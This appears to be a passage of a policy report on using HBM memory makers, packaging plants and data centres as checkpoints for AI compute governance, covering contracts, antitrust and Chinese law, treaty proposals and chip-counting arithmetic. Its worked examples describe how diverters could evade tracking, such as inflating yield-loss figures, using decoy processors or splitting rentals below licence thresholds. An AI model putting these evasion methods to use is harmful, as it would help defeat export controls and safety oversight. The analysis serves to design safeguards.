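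### What a buyer signs

Memory used to be a boom-and-bust business in which buyers could walk away when prices fell. Suppliers have used the shortage to change that. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that big AI companies and cloud providers are signing three- to five-year contracts.

Micron has published the most detail about its supply contracts. Its executives explained the terms to investors on a June call, transcribed in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. The contracts usually run from 2026 to the end of 2030 and are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. Most of the largest contracts cap the price at the spring 2026 market level and set a floor price that would still give Micron a higher profit margin than it earned at the peak of any earlier boom. The first 16 contracts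 were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller companies in the car industry. They brought in $22 billion of financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash deposits that Micron will return in the later years of the contracts.

According to 鲍, in *美光电话会*, Micron had 26 contracts worth at least $150 billion by the end of September, and the commitments customers had put up had grown to $32 billion, about 21% of what they had promised to spend. Micron had also committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, including most of its HBM.

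SK hynix has similar contracts with its 14 long-term customers. They usually last five years, require deposits, and let the price move within an agreed range. These contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company plans to keep roughly that proportion and use the rest flexibly as the market changes, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026).

In May, The Korea Times (2026) reported that SK hynix was wary of customers who offered to help pay for its factories, because such deals could tie it to particular buyers. Such deals would also make a memory maker less effective as a safety checkpoint, because it will find it hard to refuse a customer whose money built its plant.

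### Qualification and packaging

Before a chipmaker buys HBM in quantity, it tests samples with its own processor, a step the industry calls qualification. In June, Micron (2026) was shipping its newest HBM in volume for one unnamed "lead customer" while several others were still testing samples.

Through qualification, the memory maker learns which processor its stacks are for. Qualification could also help expose the decoy processors described earlier, since a smuggler who plans to throw the processor away has little reason to spend months testing it with the memory. The memory maker should question a customer that wants thousands of stacks but shows no interest in testing.

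Qualification also gives the largest buyers power over their suppliers. Samsung's earlier sales to China suggest that the memory maker doing worst with Nvidia has the most reason to be lenient with other buyers. The shortage has shifted some of this power back to the suppliers. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) claims that Nvidia cut the memory speed of its Vera Rubin platform by 13% so that more HBM would qualify, though this is a weak source.

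TSMC says much less about its packaging contracts, so most of what is known comes from analysts and unnamed people in the supply chain. Chen (2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip-design unit had recently gained a larger share of one manufacturing process. Yang (2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall.

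TSMC may be able to package at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to market talk relayed by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. That would be 43% to 67% more than the estimates for 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that customers TSMC cannot serve are going to other foundries and packaging companies. This weakens TSMC as a checkpoint, because a customer it turned away on safety grounds could go to those companies too.

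### What suppliers already ask

In January 2026 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron began asking buyers to name their own customers and say how much each had ordered, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). The three companies wanted to know whether the demand was real, since buyers in a shortage often order more than they need.

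These questions are nearly the same as those a checkpoint would ask, and they go much further than the tick box on Texas Instruments' website. The memory makers began asking them once hoarding threatened their own business, which suggests that the main obstacle to vetting is a lack of motive.

Memory makers also sign some contracts with the companies that use the processors. SK hynix's long-term customers include large cloud providers. In October 2025 OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK hynix that would require up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029, about twice the world's HBM production at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In deals like these, a memory maker knows which AI developer it is supplying, even if a chipmaker and a packaging company handle the stacks first.

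The table shows where a supplier could add a question without creating a new procedure.

| Stage of the sale | What the supplier already learns | What it could also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a long-term contract | The buyer's finances and its needs for about five years | Will the buyer let a regulator see the delivery records? |
| Qualification | Which processor the memory is for | Who are the processor's largest expected buyers? |
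| Yearly talks on HBM volume and price | The number of stacks for the next year | How many processors will they go into? |
| Check for hoarding | The buyer's customers and their orders | Have the largest of them declared their data centres to a regulator? |
| Delivery | Which plant receives the stacks | How many has the plant used, scrapped and kept? |

Most of these questions are about where the memory goes. Only the one about declared data centres comes close to addressing the safety of AI development, and it depends on having a regulator to whom owners can declare them. A memory maker could ask OpenAI how it tests its models, but its sales staff could not judge the answer. At most, they could check for a certificate from someone qualified to judge it.

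### What a refusal costs

Suppose that Alder, the invented chipmaker, orders 80,000 stacks at $500 each, and each stack costs the memory maker $75 to produce. In a shortage, the memory maker can refuse the $40 million order and lose almost nothing, because it can sell the same stacks to the next customer in the queue. In a glut, suppose the price has fallen to $250 and no other customer is waiting. Refusing Alder's order then gives up $20 million in sales and saves $6 million in production costs, a net loss of $14 million.

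Nvidia would be harder to refuse, even in a shortage, because it uses more than half of TSMC's main packaging capacity. Other chipmakers would take that capacity, but they would need months to get enough dies made to fill it. Nvidia could also move later orders to a competitor. Voluntary vetting would therefore be strictest for small and unfamiliar buyers. That would work quite well for an embargo, since front companies are usually small and unfamiliar, but poorly for a safety scheme, because the developers of the most capable models get their processors from the suppliers' most valuable customers.

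A small buyer also has few alternatives in a shortage. *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* (Wang, 2026) describes a distributor of ordinary memory that stopped taking new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones. When every supplier has sold out, one mistaken refusal could shut an honest start-up out of the market for years.

Much of this leverage would disappear in a glut. SK hynix is trying to avoid one by building the shells of its new factories early and installing equipment only as demand requires. But the long-term contracts could preserve some leverage even if prices collapsed, because a safety clause in a contract signed in 2026 would still bind the customer in 2030.

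The suppliers have already signed many of these contracts without such a clause, and customers have no reason to add one without getting something in return. Suppliers' next opportunity to add it is when customers ask for more supply or longer terms. Some SK hynix customers already want terms longer than five years, and Micron has signed contracts that run to 2031.

### What competition law allows

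American law generally lets a company choose its customers if it decides alone. Competitors that agree not to supply somebody form a group boycott, which may break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. Courts are especially suspicious when the group controls something its target needs to compete, as the three companies that make nearly all the world's HBM do.

Memory makers that jointly refused to supply a reckless AI developer would risk violating antitrust law, even if their motive was safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978, holding that the society could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

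In 2005 Samsung agreed to pay a $300 million criminal fine in the United States for fixing DRAM prices, and Hynix, now SK hynix, agreed to pay $185 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with prosecutors. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a later lawsuit claiming that the three companies had held back supply together. Companies in a market with few sellers may behave alike just because they watch each other, so a plaintiff needs further evidence of an agreement.

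Buyers sued again in June 2026, accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of using their move into HBM as an excuse to keep ordinary DRAM scarce (Saleem, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*). The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of the earlier one that had failed (Law360, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). In November Judge Noël Wise let it proceed (LitNews, 2026, *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit*) and compared the companies to "hawks flying in formation" (Tom's Hardware, *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*). The decision means only that the accusation is plausible enough to investigate.

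The litigation still makes this a bad time for the memory makers to discuss customers with each other. The plaintiffs' lawyers could cite a meeting about AI safety as an occasion when three competitors discussed who should get memory. The January checks for hoarding are less risky because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*, each company made its own. But even separate checks could attract attention if all three companies introduced the same safety questions in the same month.

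Memory makers could cooperate lawfully through an agency that collected reports of refusals, as described earlier, and warned each maker without passing on its competitors' prices or volumes. The US Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the defence applies only in American law, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. South Korea and the EU have their own rules against joint refusals, so both would have to agree to any such agreement.

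### Contract duties

A company acting alone can still breach its contracts. Suppose Alder has signed a five-year contract and paid a deposit, and in the third year the memory maker learns that Alder's largest customer has been hiding big training runs. If the contract doesn't cover this, the memory maker has to keep delivering or pay damages. Leybold faced the same choice over its furnace in India and had to pay.

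Under the sales law of nearly every American state, a seller that stops delivering to comply in good faith with a government regulation is generally not in breach, even if the regulation later proves invalid. Other legal systems have their own versions of this rule, and many contracts include one. A company that stops delivering on its own judgement has no such protection unless its contract provides it.

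A clause could let the supplier suspend deliveries if the buyer refused to answer agreed questions or gave false answers. The trigger should be a fact that a court can check, such as whether the buyer filed a declaration. A trigger such as "unsafe AI development" would be too vague, and a buyer with billions of dollars on deposit would contest it.

### Chinese laws against foreign restrictions

A supplier that turns away Chinese customers also risks punishment in China. Under rules from 2020, China's commerce ministry can put a foreign company on its "unreliable entity list" for breaking off normal business with Chinese companies or discriminating against them. It can then ban the company from trade and investment in China. In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating it over a boycott of cotton from Xinjiang. That October it listed TechInsights,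 which had found TSMC's die inside Huawei's processor.

These rules can apply to a refusal that no law requires. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies to carry out foreign governments' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. The Chinese government issued more detailed enforcement regulations in March 2025. A supplier could therefore face legal consequences in China whether it refused a Chinese customer on its own initiative or on Washington's orders.

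China has other ways to apply pressure. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, citing security risks. In September 2025 its competition regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which included continuing to supply Chinese customers. Samsung and SK hynix are more exposed than Micron or Nvidia because they own large memory plants in China.

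Beijing uses these powers selectively, and the shortage gives it a reason to be careful, because Chinese companies also need memory and punishing Samsung could leave them with less. This reason would weaken in a glut or as CXMT improved.

The risk from China may be smaller for a safety scheme than it looks. US rules already keep nearly all new HBM out of China, so suppliers would mostly be putting safety questions to buyers elsewhere. Requiring every customer, American or Chinese, to answer the same questions would also be harder to call discriminatory than banning Chinese buyers. The risk would return if suppliers presented the embargo as a safety measure.

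### Voluntary vetting or a legal duty

Voluntary vetting can start sooner than legally required vetting, because a memory maker could add a question to next year's talks without waiting for a legislature, and drop it if it proved useless. But Leybold went further than the law required only after a scandal had lost it business, and no memory maker has yet lost business over AI safety.

The case for a legal duty rests mainly on the problems above. A law would give a supplier an excuse for stopping deliveries. Competitors would not need to agree among themselves, and none could win customers by asking fewer questions. The law would apply to Nvidia's orders as well as Alder's. It would also make a public authority decide what counts as unsafe, which neither Samsung nor TSMC has the knowledge or the right to decide for the rest of the world.

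The chip industry has already argued against government involvement in a related dispute. In June 2026 a coalition of other industries asked the Trump administration to act because AI data centres were taking memory needed for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). SEMI, a trade group whose members include all three memory makers, replied that intervention would make the shortage worse and suggested tax deductions for consumer electronics instead (Morales 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*).

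The memory makers are earning record profits from the shortage, so they have good reason to defend the present arrangement. Their argument against letting officials decide who gets memory is still serious. If a government could move a careless AI developer down the queue, car manufacturers and hospitals would ask it to move them up. The argument is much weaker against a reporting requirement, which wouldn't change the queue. Memory makers already collect most of the information, and three of them would have to file it.

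Suppliers also object to voluntary vetting. ASML said that national security is a matter for governments, and a memory maker could say the same about AI safety. A company that refused an order would bear the whole cost, while everyone would share the benefit, including competitors that accepted the order.

A legal duty would last only as long as governments wanted it. According to AI Frontiers, in November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, as part of trade talks with China. A safety duty that also covered Chinese buyers could be traded away in the same way. One that applied equally to American, South Korean and Chinese customers would be less useful as a concession, but chipmakers in all three countries would have a reason to lobby against it.

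## Proposals to use suppliers for AI safety

Researchers who want to use the chip supply chain for AI safety mostly expect governments, not suppliers, to make the rules. Their plans range from a register of AI chips to a treaty that would stop production at any factory where inspectors could not track the output.

Much of this work builds on the argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. They thought governments could use computing power to track developers, influence which systems get built and by whom, and enforce rules against reckless projects. They discuss options such as an international register of AI chips, though the 19 co-authors did not agree on which were desirable. They advised leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly, and using them only where a risk is serious enough to justify acting before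 anything has gone wrong. Supplier records would not reveal one danger they warned about, a narrow, specialised model that needs little computing power.

### What the newer proposals ask of suppliers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because hidden data centres are hard to find and new techniques let developers spread one training run over many small sites, while all the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would count chips at the factory or at sites that owners had declared, then use cameras or devices on the chips to confirm that nobody had moved them. Scher and Thiergart also see a benefit in export controls, because fewer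 governments have to cooperate if most AI chips stay in a few countries.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives suppliers a much larger role in its proposal for a "Compute Pause Button", which would halt any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. An international body modelled on the IAEA would keep a register of critical machines and materials, including EUV machines, Zeiss's lenses, and the equipment for making HBM and advanced packages. Companies would declare every transfer, and a company whose inventory did not match its declarations could lose access to further supplies. Chip factories and their suppliers would also report what they produced and who bought it. Governments could then limit each year's production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled medicines.

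The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. Its staff believe that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre.

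Under this treaty, a technical body would monitor the factories that make HBM and processor dies, and the plants that test, package and assemble AI chips. If the body could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until the body could track it. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual world production of AI chips, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

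The draft is strictest about chipmaking machines. Sales of chips between member countries would normally go ahead, but every transfer of a machine would need the agreement of the whole council. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a machine can produce new ones for much longer. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so Washington could block ASML's deliveries to SMIC, as it tries to do now, and Beijing could block ASML's deliveries to Intel. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, where most of the important suppliers are, would have no seat at first. For Taiwan, the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

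Two clauses address problems described in earlier sections. The first would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a dishonest packaging plant could not simply write off good processors as scrap. The second would ban salvaging parts from discarded AI chips without permission. It would also forbid removing memory from decoy processors, if those weak processors counted as AI chips.

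*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors into chip factories and two would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be technically sufficient to follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre, and to halt production wherever that was impossible.

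| Proposal | What suppliers would do | Who would receive the information | What would trigger a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Let inspectors count chips at the factory | Inspectors acting for the parties to an agreement | Depends on the agreement; the mechanisms only detect violations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Declare transfers of key machines and materials, and report production and sales | A new international body modelled on the IAEA | A training run above the permitted size |
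| Scher and colleagues | Open memory, fabrication, testing and packaging plants to monitoring | The treaty's technical body | For a factory, output that nobody can track; for a training run, excessive size or worrying behaviour by the model |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Keep each chip traceable until its installation | Whoever enforces the agreement | For a factory, output that nobody can track |

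The similarity of these plans is weaker evidence than it looks because Scher worked on two of them, Koopmanschap worked on the other two, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial obstacles. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty yet.

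### Counting memory stacks

All of these plans depend on knowing how many AI chips exist. HBM offers a fairly simple way to estimate the number, because three companies make nearly all of it and most large AI processors need it. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose memory makers report shipping 10 million HBM stacks in a year, and each AI processor uses eight. Chipmakers can have made at most 1.25 million processors from those stacks, regardless of their own records. If inspectors can account for only 97% of the stacks, the missing 300,000 would be enough for 37,500 processors.

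*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of processors needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000, a range that includes the 37,500 in this example. If each of the 37,500 were as fast as an H100 and ran at half its top speed, together they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half hours. Under the American licence exception for HBM, a memory maker must investigate when more than 1% of the stacks are missing. Even 1% would be enough for 12,500 processors, which would pass the limit in less than a day.

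Counting stacks could not enforce the treaty's limit on small clusters, because sixteen processors would use only 128 stacks, or about one in every 78,000. A count could reveal that someone had enough memory for a large secret data centre, but it could not detect the memory in a few hidden racks.

#### Yield loss and stocks

Most of the difference between the maximum of 1.25 million processors and the real number has innocent causes. Suppose packaging plants add 400,000 stacks to inventory during the year and use the other 9.6 million. That is enough to assemble 1.2 million processors, of which 10% fail testing.

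| Where the stacks are | Stacks | Equivalent in processors |
|---|---|---|
| In the plants' storerooms | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| In processors that failed testing | 960,000 | 120,000 |
| In working processors | 8,640,000 | 1,080,000 |
| **Total shipped by memory makers** | **10,000,000** | **1,250,000** |

The chipmakers' delivery records should therefore show 1,080,000 processors. If they show only 1,042,500, 37,500 went missing between the packaging plants and the customers.

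As in the Alder example, the failure rate is the easiest number to falsify. If the plants reported a failure rate of 13% when the true rate was 10%, they could secretly sell 36,000 working processors. The draft treaty's requirement to certify the destruction of broken chips would help prevent this.

Storerooms are easier to inspect, but only if the count starts with a reliable inventory. Chinese companies stockpiled an estimated 13 million stacks before the American HBM control took full effect, more than a year's supply in this example. A register that began with the following year's shipments would have missed all of them. Companies that expected a register would also have a reason to buy early, so regulators would need to require a declaration of existing stocks and check it.

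Timing causes smaller errors. A memory maker may ship stacks in December that a packaging plant uses in March, so comparing one year's stacks with that year's processors will be slightly wrong even if everyone is honest. Comparing totals over several years would reduce the error, but a diversion would take longer to show up.

#### Chips without HBM

A count of HBM stacks would miss AI processors that use other kinds of memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output will have no standard HBM, and the American company Cerebras puts the memory on the processor itself.

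Foundries could help by reporting how many processor dies they make. Suppose each processor in the example has two dies and the foundries report 2.4 million good ones. That gives a second ceiling of 1.2 million processors. A smuggler with 300,000 missing stacks would also need 75,000 missing dies. The dies would usually come from a different company in a different country than the stacks, so the smuggler would have to deceive both companies.

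Comparing the stack and die counts also guards against a false claim about design. If a chipmaker said its processor used eight stacks but built it with four, the same stacks would make twice as many processors. The foundry's records would then show twice as many dies as the claimed design would require for that many stacks.

#### The chips that already exist

Even a perfect count of new production would leave out chips that customers already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of these to a particular company, and another 1.1 million have Chinese owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even the low end of that range is several times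 the 37,500 in the example.

Scher and colleagues argue, against some others, that old chips will still matter once new ones outnumber them, because a secret project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, however many monitored ones exist elsewhere. Their draft would therefore give countries 120 days to find and declare their existing clusters. Suppliers could help with this too, since old delivery records show which plants received memory and how much, but those records would rarely identify the chips' present owner.

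Another question is who should see the reports. Nvidia's competitors would learn a lot about its plans from a list of HBM deliveries, and Sastry and colleagues count leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of governing computing power. An international body could publish only totals, but each government would then have to trust its figures for other countries. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors face the same problem.

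### Refusing customers whose AI work is unsafe

A supplier could also refuse to supply a customer whose AI development seemed dangerous. None of the plans in the table relies on a memory maker to make that judgement. Under the draft treaty, a supplier would refuse customers whose country had not joined and transfers that the technical body had not approved. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have governments cut off companies that broke the rules.

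Suppliers are poorly placed to judge whether an AI model is safe. A memory maker ships its stacks long before the training run and never sees the model, the training data or the safety tests. It wouldn't need to see them if it only carried out decisions made by somebody who did. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could order a developer to pause a training run if the model behaved worryingly, and a memory maker could then hold back further deliveries until the developer complied.

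Holding back memory would not stop a training run, because a developer with 100,000 processors already in its data centres could finish training with those. Only its later purchases would be affected. Holding back memory would work better as a deterrent, because during the present shortage a developer that lost its place in the queue might have to wait years for replacement supplies.

The chipmakers between suppliers and AI developers are a greater obstacle. Most leading developers use processors designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, all of which are on the American list of approved chip designers. Approval depends on the risk of diversion, not on how carefully a designer's customers develop AI.

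Suppose a careless developer rents 5% of a cloud provider's processors, and the provider buys 20% of Nvidia's output. The developer then uses 1% of Nvidia's processors. If a memory maker held back 1% of Nvidia's memory stacks, Nvidia would decide which customers got fewer processors, and it might well choose a few universities. To reach the developer, the memory maker would have to persuade Nvidia to press the cloud provider to turn the developer away.

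A memory maker could require Nvidia by contract to sell only to data centres that had declared themselves to a regulator, and Nvidia could require the same of its distributors. This would be easier to enforce than the EU's clause against re-export to Russia, because the largest buyers of AI processors are few, well known and easy to sue. But a memory maker that set conditions alone could lose Nvidia's orders, and competition law makes it risky for all three major memory makers to set them together.

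Suppliers would also need to decide whom to refuse, but there is no agreed standard for which AI developers are safe. The closest legal equivalent is a threshold of computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order issued in October 2023 required reports on large training runs until it was revoked in January 2025.

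These thresholds measure a model's size, not its safety, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could be on the same side of any threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but they say nobody can predict this confidently before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues also reject capability tests as the main trigger, because people can only test for dangers they have already thought of.

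A threshold can still decide which developers have to register, and a memory maker could refuse to supply undeclared data centres without having to assess their AI. This would do less for safety than refusing to supply unsafe developers, since a reckless company could register and carry on. It would mainly ensure that a regulator knew which data centres to examine.

Registration would also depend on developers reporting their computing power honestly. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has had an independent technical way to verify these reports. Suppliers' reports could provide a partial check. If a developer declared 20,000 processors and delivery records showed 30,000 going to its data centres, the regulator would have a specific reason to visit.

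If suppliers had the final say, three memory makers could decide which companies and countries were allowed to build advanced AI. They would be under pressure from their largest customers, their governments and perhaps their own AI businesses. Samsung, for example, makes AI products as well as memory. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing power can concentrate power in a few hands, and a private veto over AI development would be an extreme case of this.

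### Checkpoints nearer the developer

Data centre operators know much more than suppliers about how their chips are used. Cloud providers' billing records cover each customer's use of power and network capacity. Ansari describes software that used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The tests did not include customers trying to hide a training run, so accuracy would probably be lower against them.

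#### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, American export controls barely regulated data centres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could therefore legally use the same chip in Malaysia over the internet.

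The licence requirement that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when customers with parent companies in China or another embargoed country get more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

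Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across neighbouring sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters, like foreign foundries, to investigate who owns their customers. This part of the rule doesn't cover HBM sold on its own, so a memory maker has no new duty to find out who will rent the processors.

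A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies and stay below the limit at every one. Ansari warns about this kind of splitting. Such splitting used to be of little use for training, because the processors in a large run have to exchange data constantly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research showing that developers can now train large models with about a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed, so the ten groups might be able to train one model together. To catch this, the cloud companies would have to report to a common authority, as memory makers would have to do with refused orders.

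The rule is meant to support the embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". BIS mentions some dangers that also worry safety researchers, such as AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction, but the rule applies to customers based on where their parent company has its headquarters, not how they develop AI.

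One exemption brings the rule closer to what a safety scheme would need. Companies can still provide unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online. A data centre relying on this exemption has to know something about what its customer is running. A safety regulator could use the same approach and require a licence only for large training runs, though such a requirement would need a different legal basis inside the United States.

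#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to a safety scheme. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

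Nvidia is the only one of the six whose main business is selling chips to the others. The six include no memory maker, packaging company or lithography company. Samsung, SK hynix, TSMC and ASML are foreign, but Micron and the packaging company Amkor are American and could have joined. Their absence makes sense if the purpose is to check how companies develop AI, since an auditor would learn nothing about that in a memory factory.

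Nvidia's participation could still matter to its suppliers. If the standards required Nvidia to know who was using its processors, its auditors could compare its sales with the number of HBM stacks it had received. This would provide much of the information in the counting example without giving memory makers any new duties. The accord does not currently go that far, and because it is voluntary, any company can leave.

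Data centres and developers can provide safety information that suppliers can't, but they are easier to hide or replace. Anyone with enough money can open a data centre, whereas very few companies could build an HBM factory. The strongest case for using both kinds of checkpoint is that suppliers' records can show how many processors should be in data centres, and checks at the data centres can show what those processors are doing.

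### Is the opportunity shrinking?

Some researchers think that governments will not be able to use the supply chain this way for much longer. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them and their components. If production spread to more companies and countries, tracking would become much harder, and the spread would be hard to reverse. Barnett thinks it is unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories, and is more concerned about the chips that already exist. Governments that expect a treaty might also stockpile chips before it takes effect.

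Ansari also worries about timing, because the devices that would help treaties most, such as meters on each chip that count its operations, do not exist in a usable form. Developing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. China may have its own EUV machines in volume by then, if the estimate of 2029 to 2031 is right.

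Suppliers' reports don't have to wait for meters on chips, because memory makers already know what they ship and to whom. This is a good argument for starting with the reports, whatever governments later do about meters.

The evidence that concentration is falling is mixed. It is not obviously falling outside China, and TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose slightly during 2026. The change is in China, where one forecast expected CXMT to make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. If it did, and the count in the illustrative example left them out, they would be nearly seven times the 300,000 stacks that went missing in that example.

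How much this matters depends on whether China takes part. Each memory stack that CXMT makes weakens an embargo. A treaty that included China would only have to add CXMT and a few others to a still-short list of factories to inspect. But the longer export controls push China to build suppliers that answer to no foreign government, the harder it would be to verify a later treaty between Washington and Beijing.

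Better software could weaken supplier checkpoints even if the number of suppliers never changed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, so about 1,400 processors could do what 37,500 do today. To keep a secret project equally difficult, inspectors would have to reduce the share of missing stacks from 3% to about 0.1%, and no packaging plant's scrap records are likely to be that accurate.

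Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking chip factories to remain effective for longer than searching for hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A chip factory would remain larger and easier to find than the data centres its chips could fill. Building a secret factory is currently impractical, but it would become more feasible if dangerous AI needed fewer and simpler chips.
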